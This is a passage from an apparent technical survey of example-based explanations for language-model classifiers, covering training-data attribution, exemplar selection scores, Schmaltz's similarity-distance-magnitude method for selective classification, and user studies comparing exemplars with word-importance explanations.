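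TRAK found about 90% of the documents when there was one per function, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Similarity between the model's representations did poorly throughout. Li and colleagues had found that it retrieved training examples of the right category well, but finding a text of the same kind is easier than finding the text from which the model learned a particular fact. Keyword search did well, mainly because each function had a unique name. Its success also shows that this test reveals little about the effect of removing a document. When 50 documents state the same fact, a method should find all of them, even though deleting any one would probably make no difference.

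Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual methods averaging over every token in a document, when only a few tokens state the fact. The ordinary loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks towards zero when the model predicts a token confidently, even if that token is the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore divided each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, and kept only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, plain gradient products then found 100% of those documents, up from 1%.

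The division has a similar effect in the three-review example. With W only, the two positive reviews now score 11.2 and 12.4, and the negative one scores 1.2. On the fact-tracing data, changing only the loss raised the accuracy drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%, so this change also helps to find documents whose removal lowers accuracy.

*On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) had already looked below the level of the document. It let any stretch of text serve as an explanation, and avoided the Hessian. It reported better results than influence functions and TracIn on a measure based on meaning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed this measure to match people's judgement of explanations, so it mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether the example influenced the model.

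### Choosing a few examples to show

A ranking of thousands of documents has to become a list of perhaps five or ten. Most systems take the top of the ranking, which may contain near copies of one text or outliers that rank highly for every input. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a selection relevance score, which measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples can together reproduce the gradient of the test text:

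score in decibels = 10 log₁₀ (‖g‖² / ‖g − Σ tⱼgⱼ‖²)

Here g is the test gradient, gⱼ is the gradient of the jth chosen example, and the weights tⱼ are non-negative and sum to one. For a group of test texts, the numerator and denominator are averages. A score of 0 means the examples do no better than a vector of zeros.

Suppose g is (3, 1) and the only chosen example has the gradient (3, 0). The squared error is 1, and the score is 10 log₁₀(10/1) = 10 decibels.

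Schoenegger and Roth tested the score on three language models with up to about one billion parameters. The table gives the average for ten examples per explanation. The "most helpful" examples are those whose removal should raise the loss most.

| Selection | Two gradient methods | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Most helpful | −21.5 and −21.8 | |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
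| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 and −0.1 | −1.0 |

They conclude that common strategies, such as showing the most influential or most helpful examples, often do worse than a random choice. The formula may account for much of this. If the chosen gradient in the small example were (30, 0), it would have the same direction but score −18.6, because the weight can't shrink it. An example with a gradient of zero would score 0. The gradient methods' top choices score below −22, so their weighted averages must typically be at least 12 times as long as the test gradients. The good result for the lowest-ranked examples may therefore reflect short gradients more than relevance.

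To validate the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and checked whether its original answer became more likely than after a step on random examples. The result's correlation with the score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0. The score is therefore informative when it is positive, but differences between negative scores mean little. The test also measures the effect of further training on the examples, not their original effect.

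Their own strategy is meant to cover the ranking rather than show only its top. A program picks examples one at a time from the 100 highest-ranked, balancing each example's rank against how well it represents candidates the list doesn't yet cover. If nine candidates are near copies and the tenth is different, the list is likely to include the tenth sooner. With keyword search, this raised the score from 22.2 to 30.0, but ignoring rank lowered it to 15.5. With the gradient methods, the gain was only about three decibels, and the scores stayed far below those of random choices.

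Schoenegger and Roth point out that relevance is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one. They didn't test whether people understand a model better with the selected examples.

### Matching the test to the claim

An auditor should decide what the examples are meant to prove before choosing a test. Retraining a small classifier a few dozen times is often practical, so the auditor can test a claim about one of its predictions by removing the retrieved examples from the training data and retraining. For a large language model, the auditor may have to estimate the effect of removal and check the estimation method by removing examples and retraining on a smaller model.

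| Claim about the examples | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model represents them like the new text | Distance in the model's own representation, with a randomised model as a control |
| The prediction depends on one example | Repeated retraining without it, compared with repeated retraining on all the data |
| The prediction depends on a group | Repeated retraining without the group, compared with removing random groups of the same size |
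| Training on them lowered the loss on the new text | TracIn with several checkpoints, checked against the measured change in loss at individual steps |
| They account for the final layer's score | Representer points, with a check that any refitted layer gives the original outputs |
| They taught the model a particular fact | Fine-tuning on invented facts with known sources, to test the retrieval method |
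| A short list represents the evidence well | Selection relevance and coverage, followed by a test with readers |

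## Using the retrieved examples to decide when to rely on a prediction

An exemplar can help someone judge a prediction even if it had no influence on the model. If a new review lies among stored reviews that the model labelled correctly, the model is probably dealing with familiar text. If the nearest stored review is unusually far away, or the model mislabelled it, the prediction needs checking. Selective classification automates this decision. A program accepts a prediction only if it estimates that the prediction is reliable, and otherwise abstains so that a person or a slower system can decide.

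### Why a high probability is not enough

A softmax probability depends only on the class scores, which can be extreme for text unlike anything in the training data. Multiplying the representation (2, 1, −1) from the three-review example by ten changes the scores to 25 and −20. The probability of "positive" is then almost exactly 1, but the nearest stored review is at a distance of 22 instead of 0.24. Schmaltz's grammar network was overconfident in this way on news sentences.

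*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) builds on the earlier finding that a vote of exemplars tends to disagree with the network where the network is unreliable. The information used in the vote should therefore help predict the network's errors, and a program can use it this way without computing the vote.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) gives the current form of the method and appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. Schmaltz founded Reexpress AI, which develops the method, and he ran all the tests of it described below. His code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

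### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Schmaltz keeps the language model fixed and trains a small exemplar layer that turns the model's last hidden vectors into 1,000 numbers per text. He also trains a linear layer that turns those numbers into class scores z, which replace the language model's own answer. He then computes two more quantities from the stored training texts.

Similarity, q, is the number of nearest neighbours in a row that the classifier predicted correctly and that share the new text's predicted class. Suppose the classifier predicts "positive" for a new review:

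| Stored review, nearest first | Label | Prediction | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | 1 |
| 2 | positive | positive | 2 |
| 3 | positive | negative | stops |
| 4 | positive | positive | not counted |

Here q is 2. If the classifier had got the nearest review wrong, q would be 0 however good the other neighbours were.

Distance, d, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer a new text is to its nearest neighbour in the support set, relative to calibration texts, which are labelled texts kept out of that set. Each true class has a share of calibration texts that are farther from their nearest neighbours than the new text is from its own, and d is the smallest of these shares. Calibration texts with q = 0 don't count. If the share is 0.7 for positive reviews and 0.4 for negative ones, d is 0.4. If the new text is farther from its nearest neighbour than any calibration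 text is, d is 0.

Magnitude is the score of the predicted class, as in softmax. The SDM activation combines all three:

SDM(z)ᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ꜀ (2 + q)^(d·z꜀)

Softmax is the special case where 2 + q equals e (about 2.72) and d is 1. For two classes with scores of 2 and 0, the output for the first class is:

| q | d | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 |
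| 98 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Any value | 0 | 0.50 |

The output is nearly certain when 98 good neighbours are close by, but it falls below the softmax value when the same neighbours are much farther away than usual. At d = 0, the classifier gives both classes the same probability.

Unless d is 0, the class with the highest score still has the highest output. The neighbours therefore affect only the confidence, whereas in a K-NN vote they determine the class. They help explain why the program accepted or rejected a prediction, but not why the classifier predicted "positive". For a rejected text, the neighbour that ended the count may be the most useful to read.

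The strict count also makes q sensitive to labelling errors. If 1% of the stored labels were wrong at random, even a text whose nearest neighbours all truly belong to its class would have only a 59% chance of reaching q = 53. A person could find and correct such labels by looking up the neighbours that ended the count.

Schmaltz points out that a developer can add labelled texts to the store after training, which changes q and d but not the predicted class. These texts can even have a label that the classifier cannot predict, such as "neutral". The count stops at any such text, so new texts that resemble it get a lower q.

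### Training

The loss for one text is −log of its SDM output for the correct class, with 2 + q as the base of the logarithm. This base has a convenient effect. If we differentiate the loss, the factor that comes from 2 + q cancels, and the gradient for the score of class i is

d × (SDM(z)ᵢ − 1) if i is the correct class, and d × SDM(z)ᵢ otherwise

For the text with q = 98 and d = 0.1, the gradient for the correct class is 0.1 × (0.72 − 1), or about −0.03, compared with −0.12 under softmax. Isolated texts therefore have less effect on training, and a text with d = 0 has none.

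Training starts with one ordinary softmax pass, because q and d mean little before the layer has learned anything. After each pass, the program recomputes q and d for every training text by comparing it with the other training texts. These values stay fixed during the next pass of gradient descent. Schmaltz repeats this process ten times, with new random starts and new splits between training and calibration texts, and keeps the version with the lowest average loss on the calibration texts, weighting both classes equally.

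### The search for a high-reliability region

The SDM output can still be overconfident. With scores of 10 and 0, it is 0.999 even at q = 0, as long as d is 1. Schmaltz therefore adds a separate requirement based on an adjusted similarity:

q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p)

where p is the output for the predicted class. For q = 98, q′ is 98 when p is 0.9999 but only about 27 when p is 0.72. If q is 0, q′ is also 0, and the program always rejects the prediction.

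The user chooses a target accuracy α, such as 0.95. The search then works on the calibration texts:

1. Remove every text with q′ = 0 and sort the rest by q′.
2. Starting from the lowest value of q′, keep only the texts at or above it.
3. For each true class, find the output for that class that 95% of its remaining texts reach. This is the class's cutoff.
4. If every cutoff is at least 0.95, stop. Otherwise move up to the next value of q′ and repeat steps 2 and 3.

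The texts that pass both requirements form the high-reliability region. A program accepts a new prediction if q′ is at least the value where the search stopped and the output for the predicted class reaches that class's cutoff. Sometimes the search finds no such value, which means the model or the data is too weak for the target.

A developer can also repeat the search with lower targets, each time removing the calibration texts already accepted. Each new text then belongs to the strictest region that accepts it, so people can review the least reliable predictions first.

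### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for the cutoffs comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses calibration data to limit how often a set of candidate labels omits the right one. Suppose 1,000 new texts are truly positive and have a high enough q′. If they are exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that both groups could have come from one shuffled pile, about 950 or more should reach the positive cutoff, and the program accepts these with the right label. It can accept at most about 50 others as negative, so on average at least 95% of the truly positive texts it accepts get the right label.

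This argument covers accuracy within each true class. Someone who sees only the predictions needs to know the accuracy within each predicted class, which can be much lower. Suppose the program accepts 1,000 positive texts and 20 negative ones, and labels 95% of each group correctly. It calls 69 texts negative (19 correctly and 50 wrongly), so only 28% of its "negative" predictions are right. Schmaltz requires cutoffs of at least 0.95 partly to prevent this, but he describes that protection as empirical.

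Reusing the calibration texts also weakens the guarantee. Schmaltz uses them to choose the best training pass, compute d and find the region, so the classifier may do slightly better on them than on new texts. Using new labelled texts for the final search would avoid this. For applications, he recommends a more cautious version that subtracts a margin from d, with a larger margin when fewer calibration texts are comparable. At α = 0.95, the margin is about 0.14 with 100 comparable texts and 0.04 with 1,000. His tests don't subtract this margin.

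New kinds of text violate the exchangeability assumption, but Schmaltz argues that the region can remain useful under some of these changes. If 99% of the new texts are strange and have q or d at 0, the program rejects them, and the remaining 1% may still behave like the calibration texts in the region. This requires texts with similar q, d and z to have similar error rates wherever they come from. Schmaltz acknowledges that no such method can detect a change in what the labels mean.

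### Film reviews and Twitter messages

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion). He used 18,000 film reviews for training and calibration, and another 1,583 for testing. To test the film-review classifiers on unfamiliar text, he also ran them on 4,750 Twitter messages, half positive and half negative.

All the rules in the tables have a target of 0.95. "Own answer" uses the language model's probability for answering Yes or No. The "ordinary layer" has the same design as the exemplar layer but trains with softmax. The Bayesian layer is a small network that learns a range of plausible values for its final weights. "Distance only" applies softmax to d·z, which leaves out q. "SDM output" accepts any prediction with an output of at least 0.95, and "SDM region" also requires it to pass the search's conditions. On film reviews, the results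 were:

| Rule | Phi-3.5: accuracy when accepted (%) | Phi-3.5: accepted (%) | Mixtral: accuracy when accepted (%) | Mixtral: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 93 | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| Ordinary layer | 99 | 84 | 99 | 87 |
| Bayesian layer | 99 | 82 | 99 | 87 |
| Distance only | 99 | 54 | 99 | 77 |
| SDM output | 99 | 81 | 98 | 90 |
| SDM region | 99 | 68 | 99 | 74 |

On familiar text, the SDM region has no advantage in accuracy over the ordinary layer, and it accepts 13 to 16 points fewer predictions. The Twitter results are very different:

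| Rule | Phi-3.5: accuracy when accepted (%) | Phi-3.5: accepted (%) | Mixtral: accuracy when accepted (%) | Mixtral: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 78 | 96 | 68 | 99 |
| Ordinary layer | 85 | 9 | 87 | 10 |
| Bayesian layer | 94 | 7 | 96 | 12 |
| Distance only | 100 | under 1 | 98 | 2 |
| SDM output | 99 | 2 | 97 | 8 |
| SDM region | 100 | 1 | 95 | 1–2 |

A user who relied on the ordinary layer would expect at least 95% of the accepted predictions to be right, but only 85% to 87% were. Two conformal methods did worse. On the ordinary Phi-3.5 layer, both accepted about a third of the messages and were right on only 68% of those. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one learned constant, barely improved on plain softmax.

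The SDM region came close to its target for both models, but it rejected many correct predictions. Without any rejection, Phi-3.5's SDM classifier labelled 88% of the Twitter messages correctly, so accepting only about 1% of them discarded nearly all of its correct predictions. Distance is a good warning that text is unfamiliar, but the classifier can still label unfamiliar text correctly.

The SDM and ordinary layers also differ in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. The ordinary Phi-3.5 layer classified only 59% of the Twitter messages correctly before any were rejected. The comparison is fairer for Mixtral, because Schmaltz also applied plain softmax to the scores of its SDM classifier. Plain softmax accepted 91% of the messages with an accuracy of 80%, so the warning signals improve reliability even when the classifier stays the same.

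Schmaltz also shuffled the words of each review while keeping its label. The SDM region accepted fewer than 1% of the shuffled reviews with Phi-3.5 and none with Mixtral. The ordinary Phi-3.5 layer accepted about 25% and was right on 97% of them. The SDM region therefore rejected many of these reviews unnecessarily, though few people would rely on a classifier for scrambled text.

### True and false statements

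The fact-checking task is harder. Azaria and Mitchell built the 6,000 training and calibration statements largely from templates and a knowledge base. They produced the 245 test statements by having a language model continue from true statements, and people labelled them. The two sets look alike to a reader, but the SDM classifier for Phi-3.5 was right on 90% of the calibration statements and only 79% of the test statements.

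| Rule | Phi-3.5: accuracy when accepted (%) | Phi-3.5: accepted (%) | Mixtral: accuracy when accepted (%) | Mixtral: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 84 | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Ordinary layer | 87 | 41 | 89 | 42 |
| Bayesian layer | 88 | 38 | 94 | 35 |
| SDM region | 100 | 12 | none accepted | 0 |
| SDM region, target 0.94 | | | 96 | 19 |

The ordinary Phi-3.5 layer correctly labelled only 40% of the false statements it accepted, a serious fault that its overall accuracy does not show. The SDM region avoided this fault by accepting only true statements, about 30 in total, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier with an underlying accuracy of about 90% could also get 30 out of 30 right, so this test is too small to confirm the 95% target.

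With Mixtral, the search found no region at a target of 0.95, so the program rejected every test statement. Lowering the target to 0.94 produced a region, but only 80% of the accepted "false" predictions were right. There were about ten of these predictions (4% of the test set), and eight of the statements were really false. All the accepted false statements had the right label, and the errors were true statements labeled "false", from the much larger group of accepted true statements. This is a small example of the difference, described above, between grouping statements by true class and by predicted class.

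The search stopped at higher values of q′ on the harder task. On film reviews, it stopped at 52 for Phi-3.5 and 63 for Mixtral. On the statements, it stopped at 95 for Phi-3.5 and at 134 for Mixtral, even with the lower target. A developer can see these values before using the classifier, and a high value is a sign that the classifier will abstain often.

### Would a simpler distance rule work as well?

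The results for d·z give a partial answer. Leaving out q reduced the share of accepted predictions from 68% to 54% on film reviews with Phi-3.5, and from 12% to 3% on the statements. A rule based on d alone rejects many ordinary texts because d is a rank. About half the texts of any class will have a nearest neighbour farther away than the median for that class, and d lowers their scores even though nothing is wrong with them, which a large q can offset.

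With Mixtral, though, the distance-only rule did about as well as the full SDM region. It accepted 77% of film reviews, compared with 74% for the full region, at the same accuracy. On Twitter it accepted about as many messages and was slightly more accurate overall, although only 78% of its very few "negative" predictions were right. The plain SDM output also did well on Twitter, accepting 8% of the messages at 97% accuracy. Searching for a region therefore makes the method more cautious, but these tests don't show that the extra caution is always worthwhile.

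Two even simpler rules, neither of which needs the special training, would be to reject a text if its nearest stored neighbour is beyond a fixed distance, or if its Mahalanobis distance from the average of its predicted class is too large. Schmaltz doesn't compare against either rule, and his distance-only rule uses a layer trained with the SDM loss, so we can't tell how much of the benefit they would provide.

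He also tried finding neighbours with the language model's own hidden vectors instead of the 1,000 learned numbers. The accepted predictions still met the target, but the program accepted fewer of them on most datasets. The learned layer therefore seems to help the program reject fewer predictions unnecessarily, though the hidden vectors already contain the information needed to flag unreliable ones.

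### Checking generated text

The same estimator can check whether a generated answer follows its instructions, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes. Schmaltz (2025), in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, studies whether a language model can be trained to make this check easier. The task is to put the last three words of a sentence in order, turning "Neat plans" followed by "fail luck. without" into "Neat plans fail without luck."

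He fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-4-E2B, which has 5.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 correct answers. In a second version, called contrastive masking, he added 5,000 wrong answers and ended every answer with a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was correct. The loss covers all of a correct answer but only the verdict of a wrong one, so the model learns to recognise wrong answers without being trained to write them.

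The estimator takes as input the answer up to where the verdict should begin, and its decision is meant to replace the model's verdict. Schmaltz trained it on 20,000 further examples, calibrated it on another 20,000, and set a target of 0.99. The table gives results on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia and shows a range where he fine-tuned a model twice. "Prepared answers" are a fixed mixture of correct answers and random reorderings, and the estimators used on them were fitted to the same kind of mixture.

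| Model and training | Sentences right (%) | Own answers accepted by the estimator (%) | Prepared answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, no fine-tuning | 27 | 0 | 52 |
| Phi-3.5, correct answers only | 91–92 | 0–0.04 | 63–64 |
| Phi-3.5, contrastive masking | 90–93 | 8–9 | 72–78 |
| Gemma, no fine-tuning | 0.2 | 63 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, correct answers only | 90–94 | 0 | 33–41 |
| Gemma, contrastive masking | 93–94 | 4–5 | 76–82 |

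Here "accepted" means the estimator was confident in its judgement, whether it judged the answer correct or incorrect. In every row with accepted answers, at least 99% of the judgements were right.

Contrastive masking clearly helped the estimator without making the models worse at the task. The estimator was also more reliable than the models' own written verdicts, which were right only 68% to 75% of the time when correct and incorrect answers were weighted equally. But it could confirm fewer than 10% of the answers from models that were at least 90% accurate. The estimator judged random reorderings much more easily than the models' own mistakes, so testing it only on artificial errors would greatly overstate its usefulness.

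The estimator accepted even fewer answers when the sentences were longer than usual. On 60-word Wikipedia sentences, it accepted at most 0.24% of the answers from models trained with contrastive masking. On 720 standard test sentences, it accepted between 4% and 26%. Accuracy on these sentences averaged 94% for one of the Phi-3.5 models, below the target, because of two answers that Schmaltz considers arguably acceptable.

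Schmaltz's essay *The Determinants of Controllable AGI* proposes preferring the model with the most accepted outputs at a given probability. But a model can score high on this measure even when its answers are wrong. The estimator accepted 63% of the untrained Gemma's outputs because it identified the answers as wrong with high confidence. A useful comparison would count only the correct answers that the estimator accepts as correct, and Schmaltz uses such a count to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

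He also suggests that a model could try again whenever the estimator rejects its answer, but has not tested this. He advises against contrastive masking without the estimator, because showing a model a very unlikely bad answer might make it more likely to produce that answer. The experiment covers one small task and two small models, so the effect on longer answers is unknown.

Companies that sell access to closed language models often don't reveal the hidden vectors that the method needs. In *Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following*, Schmaltz (2026) instead combines the outputs of several closed models with the representations of an open model. He considers this more reliable than asking a model how confident it is, but less robust than using the closed models' own hidden vectors would be. As with ProtoSurE's separate encoder,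 the distances to the exemplars then reflect the open model's representations, not those of the closed models.

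## Comparison with word-importance explanations

A person reviewing a rejected prediction may want to know which words led to it. Exemplars don't show this directly, so many tools highlight the words that affected the prediction most.

### Computing the scores

Take the review "Dull plot. 3/10." and suppose a classifier gives "negative" these probabilities as words disappear:

| Words left in the review | Probability of "negative" |
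|---|---|
| "Dull" and "3/10" | 0.95 |
| Only "3/10" | 0.93 |
| Only "dull" | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out, the deletion method introduced earlier, gives "3/10" a score of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and "dull" a score of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. "Dull" scores low because the probability is already 0.93 with "3/10" alone, even though "dull" by itself raises it from 0.50 to 0.80.

A word's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Dull" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is 0.16. The value for "3/10" is 0.29. Together they add up to 0.45, the difference between the model's output with both words (0.95) and with neither (0.50). A review of 20 words has about a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

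LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the model on many copies of the text with random words missing. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its weights as the words' importance scores. If the four texts in the table count equally, the weights are again 0.29 and 0.16. LIME normally counts copies more if they resemble the original, which moves the weights towards the leave-one-out scores.

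Integrated gradients uses the model's internal calculations. A plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's vector changed very slightly. Lyu and colleagues point out that it can be close to zero for a feature that contributes a lot. For example, the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 5, but its gradient at 5 is only 0.007. Integrated gradients therefore compares the input x with a baseline x̄, which for text is usually a set of all-zero vectors:

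score of entry i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average gradient for entry i on the straight line from x̄ to x

In the example, the score is 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493. A token's score is the sum over the entries of its vector.

### Testing scores by removing words

Researchers usually test these scores by removing the highest-scored words and running the model again. Comprehensiveness is the resulting fall in the model's confidence, and a large fall supports the scores. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highest-scored words remain, so a small fall is better. If "3/10" ranks first, comprehensiveness is 0.15 and sufficiency is 0.02, and these values are swapped if "dull" ranks first.

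Comprehensiveness is the same calculation as leave-one-out when the test removes one word, so the test favours that method by design. Lyu and colleagues make this objection to removal tests in general, and add that deleting words can leave the text ungrammatical. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words were important.

Hooker and colleagues avoided strange inputs by removing the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and retraining the model. Their image classifiers stayed fairly accurate even without 90% of the input features. But the retrained model is not the one the scores were meant to explain.

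Another way to test a word-importance method is to plant a clue in the data. A researcher shuffles the labels of a set of reviews, then changes every article to "the" in the reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that predicts these labels better than chance must be using the articles, so a good method should give the articles the highest scores. Lyu and colleagues consider this a sound check, although passing it doesn't guarantee that a method works on ordinary text.

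### A classifier that relies on "3/10"

Suppose a film site automatically labels every training review containing "3/10" as negative. Most of these reviews are negative, but some praise the film and use the number for something else. The trained classifier then labels this new review negative: "A charming film for children. Only 3/10 on the fright scale."

A word-importance method gives "3/10" a high score. This tells an auditor that the classifier relies on the string, but the auditor can't tell from the scores that the site's own labels taught it to. The nearest exemplars might be:

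| Training review | Label |
|---|---|
| A sweet family film, and just 3/10 for violence. | negative |
| My kids loved it. Scariness: 3/10. | negative |
| Dull plot. 3/10. | negative |

The first two reviews are obviously mislabeled, but the cause is harder to identify. Those two reviews and the new one all contain "3/10", but they are also all about family films, so the auditor might conclude that the classifier is biased against such films. The shared string would be easy to miss in 200-word reviews. To decide between the two explanations, the auditor could change "3/10" to "8/10" in the new review and run the classifier again.

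Real classifiers learn this shortcut. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 film reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, but replacing it with its opposite, such as 9 instead of 1, changed 34%. Scores based on deletion can understate how much a model relies on a word, because the classifier can still use the rest of the review when the rating is removed. An opposite rating can outweigh the rest of the review.

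Plain gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scored tokens in 64% of the reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ranked training reviews by relative influence and listed their most frequent tokens. No rating appeared in the top five. This automatic count treats every token as equally important, so it shows only that ratings were not among the most frequent tokens.

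Training examples are more useful than word-importance explanations when the model relies on a pattern that is not a particular word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For a question about whether veterinary science is the same as veterinary medicine, the most influential training example asked whether a certain basil was the same as sweet basil. The shared form suggested that the model relied on how a question is phrased. The researchers then changed "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed.

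Word scores also can't highlight a missing word. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes classifiers that separate sentences containing the name "John" from sentences in which a random word replaces it. Only the missing name distinguishes the second class. The highest average scores went to words at the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replacement.

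### Requirements, cost and privacy

| | Word-importance scores | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | The model's outputs, and for integrated gradients its gradients | The model's representations and a set of labelled texts |
| Cost for a 200-word review | 201 runs of the model with leave-one-out | One run and a search, once the support set exists |
| Text shown to the user | The user's own | Usually other people's |
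| Claim they can support | Changing this word changes the prediction by this much | The model represents these texts alike, and they have these labels |

Building a support set of 10,000 reviews takes 10,000 model runs, about as many as explaining 50 reviews of 200 words by leave-one-out. After that, exemplars need less computation per explanation, but the support set takes up storage. Word scores are the practical choice for someone who can only send text to a closed model and read its answers.

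Neither word-importance explanations nor exemplars are fully stable. LIME and sampled Shapley values can change between runs, and integrated gradients depends on the baseline. The nearest exemplar depends on the distance measure and the support set. Lyu and colleagues also warn that exemplars depend on how well the training data represents the texts the model will process.

Stable scores aren't necessarily informative. In the experiment with "John", sentences in the class without the name had no word that indicated their class, but their scores were still similar across training runs. The similarity was about 0.7 on a measure where random explanations would get about 0. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that scoring methods have built-in biases towards particular words and positions, so part of this consistency may come from the method rather than the model.

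Exemplars raise a privacy problem that highlighted words mostly avoid. In the hospital-note system by Schmaltz and Beam, a person who checks one patient's billing codes reads text from other patients' notes. A developer could use public texts as the support set instead. The exemplars would still show which texts the model represents similarly, but the developer could no longer use them to find wrong labels in the private training data.

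### Can people predict what the model will do?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early controlled comparison with 32 trained undergraduates and analysed 2,166 of their responses. They used short film-review excerpts, and records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so participants couldn't do well by giving the true label. The test of Proto-lm by Xie and colleagues did not have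 this safeguard.

The study covered LIME and four other explanations:

- Anchor lists words or values that almost guarantee the prediction when they are present.
- The decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the prediction.
- The prototype method shows the most similar prototype.
- The composite explanation combines all four methods.

Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals.

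| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped on text. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.6 points in the forward test. Only the gain was statistically significant. Across the 20 comparisons in the two groupings, chance alone would likely produce about one significant result, and they found two.

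The prototype method could show up to six important words alongside the prototype, so it also did not test examples alone. In one successful case, the model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The prototype was another lukewarm review, and the method marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the reviews similar. The altered review kept both words, and five of six responses correctly said the prediction would stay the same, up from three of six.

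Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On film reviews, LIME averaged 4.8 out of 7 and prototypes 4.5, but the ratings didn't predict whether people answered correctly. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written explanations of why a review was fake. The written explanations got higher ratings for understanding, satisfaction and trust, but these ratings measure plausibility, so they too may not predict whether people answer correctly.

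### Accuracy and over-reliance

Predicting a model's behaviour is different from making a good decision with its help. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Scores for individual features didn't improve decisions compared with having no AI help, and they increased over-reliance, which means following a prediction when it is wrong. Examples reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the model did alone.

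Each example-based explanation showed two similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true label for each. Participants could therefore see when the model had been wrong about a similar case, which feature scores can't show. This supports displaying the true label next to the prediction, but the study was small and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature scores at encouraging appropriate reliance on the model.

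Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an older experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by these amounts:

| Explanation | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two nearest examples | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that highlighted words are better than examples. Random highlights helped nearly as much as the examples did, which suggests much of the gain came from something other than the content of the explanations. People may have read more carefully or trusted the model more. The reanalysis measures accuracy but not over-reliance, so it can't separate these possibilities.

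Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on sentiment in product reviews, where explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. They found that the explanations added almost no useful information to what people already used in their own decisions. People can usually recognise sentiment for themselves, so a sentiment task is poorly suited to testing whether either kind of explanation helps.

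Recent experiments on over-reliance have compared other kinds of explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system. The table shows how often they were wrong when the AI was wrong.

| What they saw | Tutors (%) | Crowd workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's label only | 66.0 | 75.5 |
| Label and highlighted text | 65.4 | 79.2 |
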